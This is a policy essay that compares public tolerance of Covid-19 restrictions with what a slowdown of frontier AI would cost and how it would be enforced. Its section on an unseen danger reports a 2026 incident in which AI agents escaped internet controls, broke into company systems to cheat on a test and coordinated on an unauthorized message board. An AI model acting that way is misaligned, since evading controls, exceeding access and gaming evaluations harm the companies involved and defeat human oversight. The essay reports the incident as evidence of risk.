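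Pandemic fatigue is a gradual weariness with following health advice and hearing about the virus. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measured it in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. The more tired people were, the less they reported following the advice. That alone is weak evidence that fatigue reduces compliance, because people who never cared for masks might also describe themselves as tired of them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,584 people in which they directly manipulated the loss of motivation, and it made participants less inclined to follow the advice in future. The experiment measured intentions, so the effect on actual behavior could be smaller.

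As 2020 went on, people kept their distance from others less but wore masks more. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in pooled survey answers from almost 240,000 people in 14 countries. Keeping away from friends gets harder with every week, whereas wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit. Distancing also declined less in countries where people tend to trust one another.

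The length of a lockdown seems to have mattered more to people than its strictness. In a German experiment summarized in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, making a lockdown longer reduced acceptance most, while its extent and flexibility had little effect. People surveyed in Spain were also less willing to be confined the longer the confinement would last. But in an Italian experiment by Belle and Cantarelli, length hardly mattered once people knew the effects on income and deaths. People may dislike long lockdowns largely because they assume longer ones will have worse effects, which would reconcile these results.

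Actual support also persisted, but it weakened. American surveys cited in the same paper found that support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then held steady until November. On average, British people still supported every measure that one survey asked about, though less strongly than before.

The most detailed record of support over a longer period comes from the Netherlands. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* analyzes answers that 20,475 people gave in six rounds, twelve weeks apart, between December 2020 and March 2022. The questions covered keeping a distance, avoiding crowds, wearing masks on public transport, getting tested and staying at home when ill. Support was high at the start. For most of the measures, it then rose and fell with the severity of the epidemic and the strictness of the rules, while the share of people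 following the measures stayed mostly stable.

People in the Netherlands seem to have adjusted their opinions of the rules to the danger, and many kept following the rules through periods when they supported them less. If fatigue had been the main influence, support should have kept falling over the months, but it did not. Adherence was self-reported, though, and people tend to overstate it. Also, none of the five behaviors is nearly as burdensome as closing a business or keeping a child out of school.

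### From fatigue to political discontent

People can keep obeying a rule while losing patience with the government that made it. In *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in the United States and seven European countries, including Denmark, France and Britain, during 2020 and 2021. They asked whether respondents felt able to keep up with the restrictions for much longer. According to *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, which reviews their results, fatigue rose over time, when the rules were stricter, and when the epidemic became less severe. Jørgensen and colleagues linked fatigue to sympathy for protests and belief in conspiracy theories.

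*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* supports this with surveys that followed the same people in four Western democracies through the first year of the pandemic. When people felt more burdened by the pandemic, they became less satisfied with their political system, more open to populist ideas, and more likely to believe and share misinformation. Their support for democracy itself did not fall. Because the study compares each person with themselves at an earlier date, permanent differences between people can't explain these results.

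People's sense of solidarity with one another also held up. That fits the evidence that many people accepted restrictions partly for the sake of others, and it suggests that those who became frustrated blamed the authorities rather than their neighbors. But in October 2024, 72 percent of Americans said the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together. The solidarity study covers only the first year, before the arguments over vaccine mandates, and by 2024 Americans may have been thinking mostly of those arguments.

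### Limits on emergency powers in the United States

American opponents of the restrictions not only voted against the politicians who had imposed them but also changed the law to make such restrictions harder to impose again. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to a count by KFF Health News.

Ohio's legislature passed a bill that let it cancel health orders and limited states of emergency to 90 days unless lawmakers extended them. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican who had closed schools and businesses early in the pandemic, vetoed the bill, and legislators from his own party led the vote to override him. Kentucky's legislature limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days. Other states restricted mask mandates or shifted decisions from local health officials to elected politicians.

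These laws are an imperfect guide to public opinion, since Republican legislatures passed most of them and were often in dispute with a governor or with health officials in Democratic cities. In a Pew survey in August 2021, 62 percent of Americans still thought the health benefits of the restrictions had been worth the costs, while 37 percent did not (Mascarenhas, *Most Americans believe the health benefits of Covid-19 restrictions are worth the costs*). A determined minority that controls enough state legislatures can limit what a future governor may do, even if most Americans disagree.

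Pennsylvania is an exception because voters there decided directly. In May 2021 they narrowly approved amendments to the state constitution that end a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and that let the legislature end one sooner by a simple majority. Both parties had an interest in the outcome, and few people vote in a spring primary, so the margin is limited evidence of what the public wanted. The voters rejected letting a governor alone keep an emergency going for as long as he thought necessary, but the amendments left the state free to close businesses in another pandemic.

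### China's exit from zero-Covid

China kept its restrictions longer than almost any other country and dropped them more abruptly. Under its zero-Covid policy, officials tried to stamp out every outbreak by testing whole cities, confining residents to their homes and sending infected people to quarantine centers. For two years this kept deaths very low, and most of the country lived fairly normally. Most Chinese respondents to the survey by Alsan and colleagues had been willing to give up rights.

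The Omicron variant, which spread much faster than earlier ones, made the policy far more burdensome. In the spring of 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months, and some residents struggled to get food. Other cities went in and out of lockdown through the summer and autumn. Repeated lockdowns and mass testing may well have increased fatigue among Chinese residents, as *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* suggests.

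On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Urumqi, a city in the western region of Xinjiang. Many of the city's residents had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had kept residents from escaping or delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Over the following days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper to stand for everything they weren't allowed to say, and a few called for Xi Jinping, the country's leader, to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the policy, letting people with mild infections stay at home and ending most compulsory testing.

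The protests probably hastened this decision, but they were not the only cause. The government had begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, local authorities were running short of money for testing, and Omicron was already spreading in Beijing and elsewhere despite the restrictions. The policy might have collapsed within weeks even if nobody had protested.

The Chinese government had made few preparations for the end of its zero-Covid policy, and many of the oldest people had not had a booster dose. Officials reported about 60,000 Covid-related deaths in hospitals over the first five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated about 1.87 million more deaths than usual among people aged 30 and over in the first two months.

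So public patience ran out shortly before the danger was greatest. Because the restrictions had worked, few people in China had seen anyone die of Covid-19, and this removed the most obvious reason to put up with the restrictions. New Zealand and Western Australia had also kept the virus out, but people there could live normally behind a closed border, whereas China in 2022 needed repeated lockdowns to do so. The Chinese government also gave households little direct financial help and never announced when or how the policy would end.

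### How Americans remember the restrictions

American polls still show majorities behind most of what governments did, but the answers depend a good deal on the question.

*5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 9,593 adults from October 2024. Forty-four percent thought the restrictions on public activity in their area had been about right, 38 percent thought there should have been fewer, and 18 percent thought there should have been more. Fewer than half therefore approved of what was done, but 62 percent thought the restrictions were either about right or too lenient. The same share told Pew in 2021 that the benefits were worth the costs, though the two questions differ enough that the match may be partly luck.

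People are more favorable when pollsters name a particular measure. This is how the respondents to YouGov's survey of March 2025 judged six of them:

| Measure | Share calling it the right decision |
|---|---|
| Working from home where possible | 71% |
| Social distancing | 70% |
| Masks indoors in public | 68% |
| Direct payments to citizens | 65% |
| Closing schools and teaching remotely | 60% |
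| Closing nonessential businesses | 47% |

Even for business closures, only 34 percent called the decision wrong. Opinion has also become more favorable since a year earlier, when 51 percent approved of the school closures and 40 percent of the business closures. Each survey had a margin of error of about four points, so part of that change could be chance, but the surveys show no sign that Americans are steadily turning against the restrictions in hindsight.

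A spring 2024 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024) and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found similar results. Seventy percent of respondents thought requiring masks in shops and businesses had generally been a good idea, 63 percent thought the same about closing indoor restaurants, and a majority thought so about closing schools.

KSL's *Pandemic policies under scrutiny* describes a Deseret News poll in which most registered voters said that the measures had infringed on personal freedoms, and more said that the restrictions had affected their lives for the worse than for the better. These results are compatible with the other polls, because a woman who missed her father's funeral can believe that the rules took away a freedom and made her life worse, and still think that they were justified.

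The later national majorities also hide a wide gap between the parties, with high approval among Democrats and substantial opposition among Republicans. In the Pew survey, 62 percent of Republicans said there should have been fewer restrictions in their area, compared with 15 percent of Democrats. In the YouGov survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans approved of having closed nonessential businesses. At the beginning of the pandemic, most people in both parties had agreed with closing businesses and limiting gatherings.

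### Whether the lockdowns were necessary

How people judge a past sacrifice depends partly on whether they think it was needed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found that the sacrifice was needed, but only because ministers had acted so late. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late".

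The UK government advised people to keep their distance and isolate if ill on 16 March 2020, and made staying at home compulsory a week later. According to the Inquiry, earlier restrictions might have shortened the compulsory lockdown or made it unnecessary, but by the time ministers considered one, they had no acceptable alternative. If they had imposed the lockdown on 16 March, about 23,000 fewer people in England would have died by 1 July.

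That number comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have responded to an order a week earlier, when they were less frightened. The finding about timing doesn't depend on the exact figure, because infections were growing fast and each day's delay left more of them to bring down. If the Inquiry is right, officials who held back for fear of exhausting the public's patience ended up asking people to put up with more.

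The Inquiry also found that all four governments entered the first lockdown without a plan for leaving it and without considering seriously enough how it would affect schoolchildren and vulnerable people. Hallett said in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* that the Inquiry was far from advocating national lockdowns and that governments should avoid them if at all possible.

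An article in UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, accused the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths, and of choosing witnesses who made its conclusion inevitable.

The most prominent academic case against the restrictions is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They point out that pandemic plans written before 2020 had described the evidence for closing schools and businesses as weak and had warned of the harms. They argue that officials set this advice aside within weeks, and that experts who raised the harms were treated as dangerous instead of being answered. The benefits went disproportionately to professionals who could work at home, while others kept working in person, for example delivering food. Macedo and Lee also compare American states and find that, before vaccines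 arrived, those with stricter rules did not have fewer Covid deaths.

The comparison of states is the part most open to challenge. Governors tended to impose strict rules because their outbreaks were bad, so strict states can have as many deaths as lenient ones even when the rules save lives. New York had one of the worst outbreaks before anyone knew how to treat the disease. Economists studying business closures compared neighboring towns instead of whole states because of this problem. Sweden's record gives some support to each side. Its death rate in 2020 was far above Denmark's, but by several estimates its total excess deaths over the first three years were among the lowest in Europe.

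Macedo and Lee's complaint about how governments made the decisions is harder to answer. The Inquiry disagrees with them about the need for a lockdown but makes much the same criticism of British ministers. A person can think both that the first lockdown saved many lives and that governments asked for an enormous sacrifice without working out who would bear it.

### When consent lasted

Trust in the people giving the advice changed more than anything else pollsters measured. In March 2020, 84 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats thought public health officials were doing a good or excellent job. By January 2022 the Republican figure had fallen to 26 percent, and in late 2024 it was still 35 percent, compared with 79 percent of Democrats. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 to 61 percent between April 2020 and October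 2023.

Republican support for the restrictions collapsed over the same period, but it's difficult to tell which came first. People who stop trusting officials have less reason to accept their recommendations, but people who have lost a business to a closure may also decide that the officials who recommended it are incompetent. Party leaders and the news media could have driven both. Tyson and colleagues found that 80 percent of Republicans thought the media had exaggerated the risks, compared with 30 percent of Democrats, so the two groups were judging the restrictions partly on different estimates of the danger.

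There is better evidence that a visible threat sustained consent. Dutch support followed the course of the epidemic, fatigue in eight countries grew when the danger receded, and the experiment by Alsan and colleagues showed that worry itself made people more willing to give up rights. This is a problem for any policy of prevention, because people see less danger when it works.

People also want to know when a restriction will end. In the 2024 Harvard survey, 64 to 71 percent of Americans said they would probably support each of four Covid-era measures in a future pandemic, and 64 percent of Republicans would support at least one. The de Beaumont Foundation reports that such policies would be most likely to win broad support if they had clear timeframes, focused on people at high risk and left room for personal choice. An end date helps only if people believe it, and they will be less likely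 to believe the next one if the government keeps extending a three-week lockdown.

The evidence that payment sustained consent is mostly indirect. Rich countries compensated people on a huge scale and kept majority support, but almost all of them did so at once, so there is little to compare them with. The trouble with self-isolation in Britain and the lack of household support in China both suggest that money mattered. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent of Americans worried that future pandemic policies would harm the economy, including many who said they would support those policies.

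Payment and a credible end also depend on each other. A government can replace most of a country's lost wages for some months, and Britain did so for a year and a half, but this is so expensive that the government has to be able to tell taxpayers what they are waiting for. From late 2020, governments could point to a vaccine. Before that, and in China even afterwards, they were asking people to wait without being able to say how long.

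## How restricting AI differs from restricting contact in a pandemic

Most people put up with the restrictions of 2020 while they could see the danger and governments were covering much of the cost. A restriction on frontier AI would be easier to accept than a lockdown in that it would interfere far less with daily life, since nobody would have to stay at home or close a restaurant. But it would be harder to accept in that people would be giving something up because of a danger they haven't seen and can't avoid on their own.

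### Why people can't protect themselves individually

Someone who feared Covid-19 in March 2020 could lower their own risk immediately by staying home, but giving up chatbots does not protect a person from a company losing control of a very capable AI system. Private caution probably did more than law to shrink the US economy in 2020, and it has almost no counterpart in the case of AI.

This makes a slowdown harder to bring about, because it would depend entirely on the law. It also makes public tolerance harder to measure. Economists could tell how frightened people were of the virus from their phone and bank records, but no such record shows how much they fear a loss of control over AI. People who avoid chatbots may be worried about their privacy or their children's homework instead.

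People who can't protect themselves have more reason to want a law. In 2020 an anxious retiree could stay indoors and still oppose closing the bars. Someone equally anxious about AI can only vote, protest or write to a politician. So Americans who keep using AI might still accept slowing it down.

### The cost of stopping something people want

Orders to stay at home did less economic damage than they seemed to, because customers had mostly stopped coming already. AI companies are not cutting back on their own. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that five big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together put more than $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, about four times what they had spent in 2020, and he expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026. A law against training larger models would stop work these companies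 badly want to do, so the law would be responsible for the whole economic cost. In that respect it would be more like a lockdown in a city with few Covid-19 cases than one in New York.

But the full cost of restricting AI could still be less than part of the economic cost of a pandemic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom in data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. This spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad and imports don't count toward American output. Share prices also rose with the boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend. Counting both effects, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher than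 it would have been without the boom.

Furman estimates that if the AI boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. GDP would then be about 0.5 percent below where it would otherwise have been in the first year and 0.75 percent below in the second, a total loss of 1.25 percent of a year's output. The 2020 loss was about 4 percent, of which legal orders probably caused 0.5 to 2 percentage points. By this estimate, a collapse of the entire AI boom would cost the United States about as much over two years as the orders did in 2020.

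A slowdown wouldn't necessarily end the boom, either. Companies could keep building data centers to run the models they already have, and Americans would still use them.

The cost could be higher for two reasons. First, Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he calls "debatable and not large" so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effects on productivity and the labor market to be small so far, so this omission matters more for later years than for 2026.

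The other reason is debt. The big technology companies' investment is growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in, so they are turning to leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow along with their spending. In the Federal Reserve's model, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, but real busts can be worse because lenders who have lost money on data centers may stop lending to other borrowers. Furman warns that his results come from just one model.

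### Who would pay

Lockdowns cost waiters, hotel cleaners and shopkeepers their income, and took away everyone's freedom to meet other people. Slowing AI would first hurt shareholders, lenders, chipmakers and the people who build data centers, while most workers would lose nothing they now have.

This should make a slowdown easier to accept, and some workers would even welcome it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to protect the country's workforce. Theusch might see a slowdown as a way to keep his job, whereas people in 2020 were asked to risk theirs for safety.

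But the losses would reach beyond Silicon Valley. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* links roughly 40 percent of the US stock market to expectations about AI, and about a third of Americans' wealth to the same shares. So a teacher with a retirement account is an AI investor, even if she doesn't know it. Compensating the people who lost most would also be harder to justify than it was in the pandemic. Governments paid furloughed waiters because the waiters were poor and blameless, and few voters would feel the same about the shareholders of a company that had bet on AI. An electrician who had moved to Texas to wire data centers would have a better claim to compensation.

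### What a year's delay could cost later

Slowing AI would mostly mean giving up future benefits. The size of that loss depends on how much AI would have raised economic growth. Nobody knows this, but it is easy to calculate the loss under different assumptions.

Suppose the US economy would grow by 2 percent a year without further advances in AI and by 10 percent with them. If those advances arrive a year late, the economy grows by 2 percent instead of 10 percent that year, leaving output at 1.02 ÷ 1.10 = 92.7 percent of what it would have been. Growth then speeds up from this lower base, so output stays 7.3 percent lower in every later year.

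| Growth with advanced AI | Output lost in each year | Loss per American in the first year | When the losses add up to more than 4% of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | $400 | Ninth year |
| 3% | 1.0% | $850 | Fifth year |
| 5% | 2.9% | $2,600 | Second year |
| 10% | 7.3% | $6,800 | First year |

The dollar figures are based on GDP per person of about $85,000, as is the $3,400 loss for 2020. The table shows the effect of completely stopping AI's contribution for a year. Halving that contribution would cost about half as much.

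On the most optimistic assumption about AI, a year's delay would cost more than the pandemic did, and the cost would continue for as long as the economy kept growing. But nobody would become poorer than before. Average GDP per person would rise from $85,000 to $86,700 in the first year with the delay, instead of to $93,500 with 10 percent growth, and incomes would reach every later level about nine and a half months late. People generally mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, so this loss should be easier to accept than a loss of the same percentage was in 2020.

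Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. This gives supporters of a slowdown a reason not to combine the cost in the top row with the danger described by the most worried experts. Someone who fears extinction within ten years should probably expect the costs in the lower rows. People who expect AI to add half a point to growth have less to lose from a delay, but also less reason to want one.

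### Medical progress and the risk worth taking

Jones's paper concerns how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his main example, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it. Adopting AI also carries a single, immediate chance, δ, that everyone dies. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

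The highest acceptable value of δ depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. A person who already has plenty still gains a good deal from having twice as much when γ is close to 1, but much less when it is 2 or 3.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, with faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, if AI also halves the death rate |
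|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion (γ) at 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible, even unlimited wealth would justify only about a 7 or 3 percent risk of dying, respectively. People with enough to live on would rather stay alive than gamble for more. In his August 2025 slides, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs might be less averse to risk. If so, the people who run AI companies could sincerely think a risk is worth taking when most of the public would refuse it.

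Better medicine changes the result because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. In the model, only the total risk of death matters, whether from cancer or an AI catastrophe. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent, life expectancy would double to 200 years, and a risk of AI catastrophe of more than one in four would be acceptable.

The strongest economic argument against slowing AI is that delay could postpone medical advances that save lives. The case against lockdowns has no equivalent. If AI could immediately halve the US death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 1.7 million more deaths, or half a percent of Americans, which is more than Covid-19 killed in the country. In practice, new treatments take years to test and reach patients, so a year's delay in AI would affect far fewer lives in its first year.

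Slowing AI would also help and hurt different groups. Covid restrictions mostly protected the old and placed a heavy burden on the young. With an AI slowdown, an elderly cancer patient might lose her last chance of a cure, while a healthy child has more years to lose in an AI catastrophe.

But the percentages in the table describe a choice between using AI now and never using it. A slowdown means using it later, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. His equations imply that, with γ at 2 and a 1 percent risk of extinction, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 0.8 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait has to bring the risk below about 0.4 percent. So medical gains make a delay harder to justify, but justifying a year's wait still takes a much smaller reduction in risk than justifying giving up AI altogether.

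Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, examines pauses directly. Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in his results some pause is now the best choice in certain cases. No model can establish whether a year of safety research would lower the risk, and Jones says he is not trying to settle whether AI should be shut down.

One of Jones's assumptions probably leads him to overstate how much risk is acceptable. He treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's own risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction would be much worse.

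### A danger nobody has seen

Even in places that Covid-19 had barely reached, such as New Zealand, people knew what it had done elsewhere. But an AI catastrophe that threatened the whole world would not strike one country a few weeks before the others. A slowdown is harder to accept because the evidence for that risk consists of arguments, experts' forecasts and much smaller failures.

The most serious of those failures so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models as agents, which can take many steps on their own to complete a task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. They did this mainly to cheat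 on the test by finding the answers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes an attack that AI agents carried out over several days. No human told them to do this, and they coordinated it on a message board they had set up without permission. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

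Experts had predicted for years that AI systems would evade controls in pursuit of a goal, so the break-in is evidence for part of what they fear. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". If a frightening incident can raise public concern the way visible deaths do, this one should have raised it noticeably.

The polls show little sign of it. In a survey from 25 to 27 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March.

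None of this is conclusive, because the two questions about speed came from different pollsters, and both polls took place after the disclosure, so they would miss an immediate jump in concern. The question about daily life also measures fear of catastrophe poorly. When Quinnipiac University asked about that directly, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and only 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own, even though agents had just done so in the break-in.

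The break-in had less effect than a rising death toll because nobody died, most people had never heard of Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported that its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Even OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the public could hardly have noticed the danger.

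The incident seems to have had more effect on people who build AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition supporting an international system that could slow AI down, although Axios links the petition to a series of alarming disclosures that year. In 2020 ordinary people could judge the danger from local deaths, but with AI they depend much more on experts to explain what an incident means. Trust in those experts therefore matters more, and American trust in public health officials collapsed along party lines within two years.

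An AI incident that killed many people would probably change public opinion much faster. But if governments wait for one before restricting AI, they lose the chance to prevent it, and the first disaster might be too large to recover from.

### What could end a pause

A pause in AI has no obvious end, whereas people waiting for a Covid-19 vaccine could expect trials to show within months whether it worked.

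The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The letter sets no end date, nobody has agreed how to tell when scientists have reached a consensus, and a few determined skeptics could prolong the ban for years. Voters told to wait for that consensus would be more like people living under China's Covid restrictions in 2022 than people waiting for a vaccine.

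A government could instead set a fixed term, such as six months, after which the pause would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. A fixed term is easy to understand, but it might end without any progress on safety. The government could also let training resume once companies met particular requirements, such as proving they could detect and stop agents that broke the rules. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale after the break-in, when it delayed some training of its most advanced models while it improved its security and monitoring.

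Jones's reasoning suggests a more general rule, which is to wait until another year would no longer lower the risk enough to justify the delay. But nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell whether a year had lowered it from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

An end date matters less for an AI slowdown than for a lockdown, because most people's lives would go on as usual. Patients don't ask when the government will stop requiring trials of new drugs. Mandatory safety tests for AI could also be permanent, provided that companies could pass them and release better models. A complete pause would be harder to sustain without a clear end, especially once people began to hear about treatments they were missing.

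### Policing companies instead of households

To enforce a lockdown, a government has to influence the behavior of millions of people. Training a frontier model takes far fewer people and requires equipment that is expensive and hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could use these constraints to restrict AI, and how they could lose the ability to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

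Under the plan he describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Owners of AI chips would have to keep all but small clusters of them in monitored data centers. Inspectors would check that nobody was using those chips for banned training, and governments would track new chips from the factory. People could still use existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

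Restrictions on AI are easier to enforce than restrictions on a population because most of the world's AI computing power is in a relatively small number of large data centers, and a few factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Most people wouldn't notice these restrictions, whereas pandemic rules brought police into parks and kept people from funerals.

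But this advantage could shrink quickly, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. At the higher rate, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. The government would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting smaller operators, and smuggled chips would become more of a problem. If someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a home computer, enforcing the limit would again mean watching the whole population.

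Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. They might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Such rules would affect few people but would limit their freedom much more than a safety test would.

A restriction on AI can also fail with fewer violations. A lockdown that four fifths of people obey still prevents many infections, but a ban that five companies obey may fail altogether if a sixth secretly trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Models are easy to copy, and Barnett points out that nobody has found a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Violations matter less for a slowdown meant to give companies and governments more time, because a few of them would not use up all the time gained.

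### Rivals abroad

New Zealand and Denmark could protect their own people from Covid-19 whatever other governments did. A country that slows its own AI development gets no such protection, because a dangerous model built elsewhere could harm people everywhere. The country may also fall behind its rivals.

The most common argument against slowing AI is that a country that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. President Trump has used this argument to oppose a slowdown. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who warned that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" describe the same problem between companies, where any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A national law could solve the problem among American companies, but not between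 the United States and China.

The public seems less worried about China than politicians are. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control. But respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

Roussel and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to find out when two rival countries would each be better off pausing the development of superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. If its rival is pausing, a country does better to pause as well when

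C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (chance of losing if both pause) − 1

Here σ measures uncertainty about whether greater capability will bring victory. For two equally capable countries, with a winner that gains everything (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Both countries race if their leaders think the harm from a catastrophe (C) would be less than 1.6 times the gain from winning. Above that, each is willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. By a similar formula, a country would pause while its rival kept racing only if C were above about 8.9.

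Between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but either outcome can last. Which outcome occurs depends on trust and on whether each country can check what the other is doing. If losing matters less (W = 0.7), the range begins at about 0.8.

The results are less encouraging when one country is well ahead. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both pause, it will pause once C reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The rival has more to gain from cutting corners, so it won't pause until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader's pause could let the rival catch up, which American opponents of a slowdown fear.

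The model shows that a race isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that either government now sees the danger in a way that would make it stop. In the model, each country is a single decision-maker that chooses only once, and both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but they think it is growing as concern about AI increases. Two of them have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

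A limited slowdown in one country could still be useful. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend a few months on safety and remain in front. They could use that lead only once, and Axios reports that Chinese models that anyone can download are catching up. Barnett argues that a longer slowdown would require countries to verify one another's compliance. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons sites despite deep mistrust. Rivalry therefore makes a long pause much harder to achieve than a lockdown, but it is a weaker objection to a short delay for safety tests.

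### Whether waiting makes restraint costlier

British ministers delayed the first lockdown in March 2020 and probably needed a longer one as a result. Barnett makes a comparable argument about AI: as businesses, armies and individuals come to rely on it, the immediate drawbacks of restricting it will grow and become more obvious. Companies will have invested on the assumption that models will keep improving. People may grow attached to AI companions, or credit AI with a new cancer drug, and oppose any limit on it.

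A slowdown in 2026 would disrupt less than the same slowdown in 2030, because much of the investment in AI is still to come. Furman estimates that data centers alone will have raised GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 if spending holds at the level expected this year, and by about 0.7 percent if it keeps growing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that data center investment will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than railroad investment at its peak, and much of the money will be borrowed. Most American firms also still use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues.

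Dependence on existing models is a weaker part of the argument. A hospital that relies on an AI system to read scans could keep using it under a ban on training larger ones, and would lose only the improvements it had expected. But if companies had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments might have to restrict its use as well, and people who relied on it would lose something they had.

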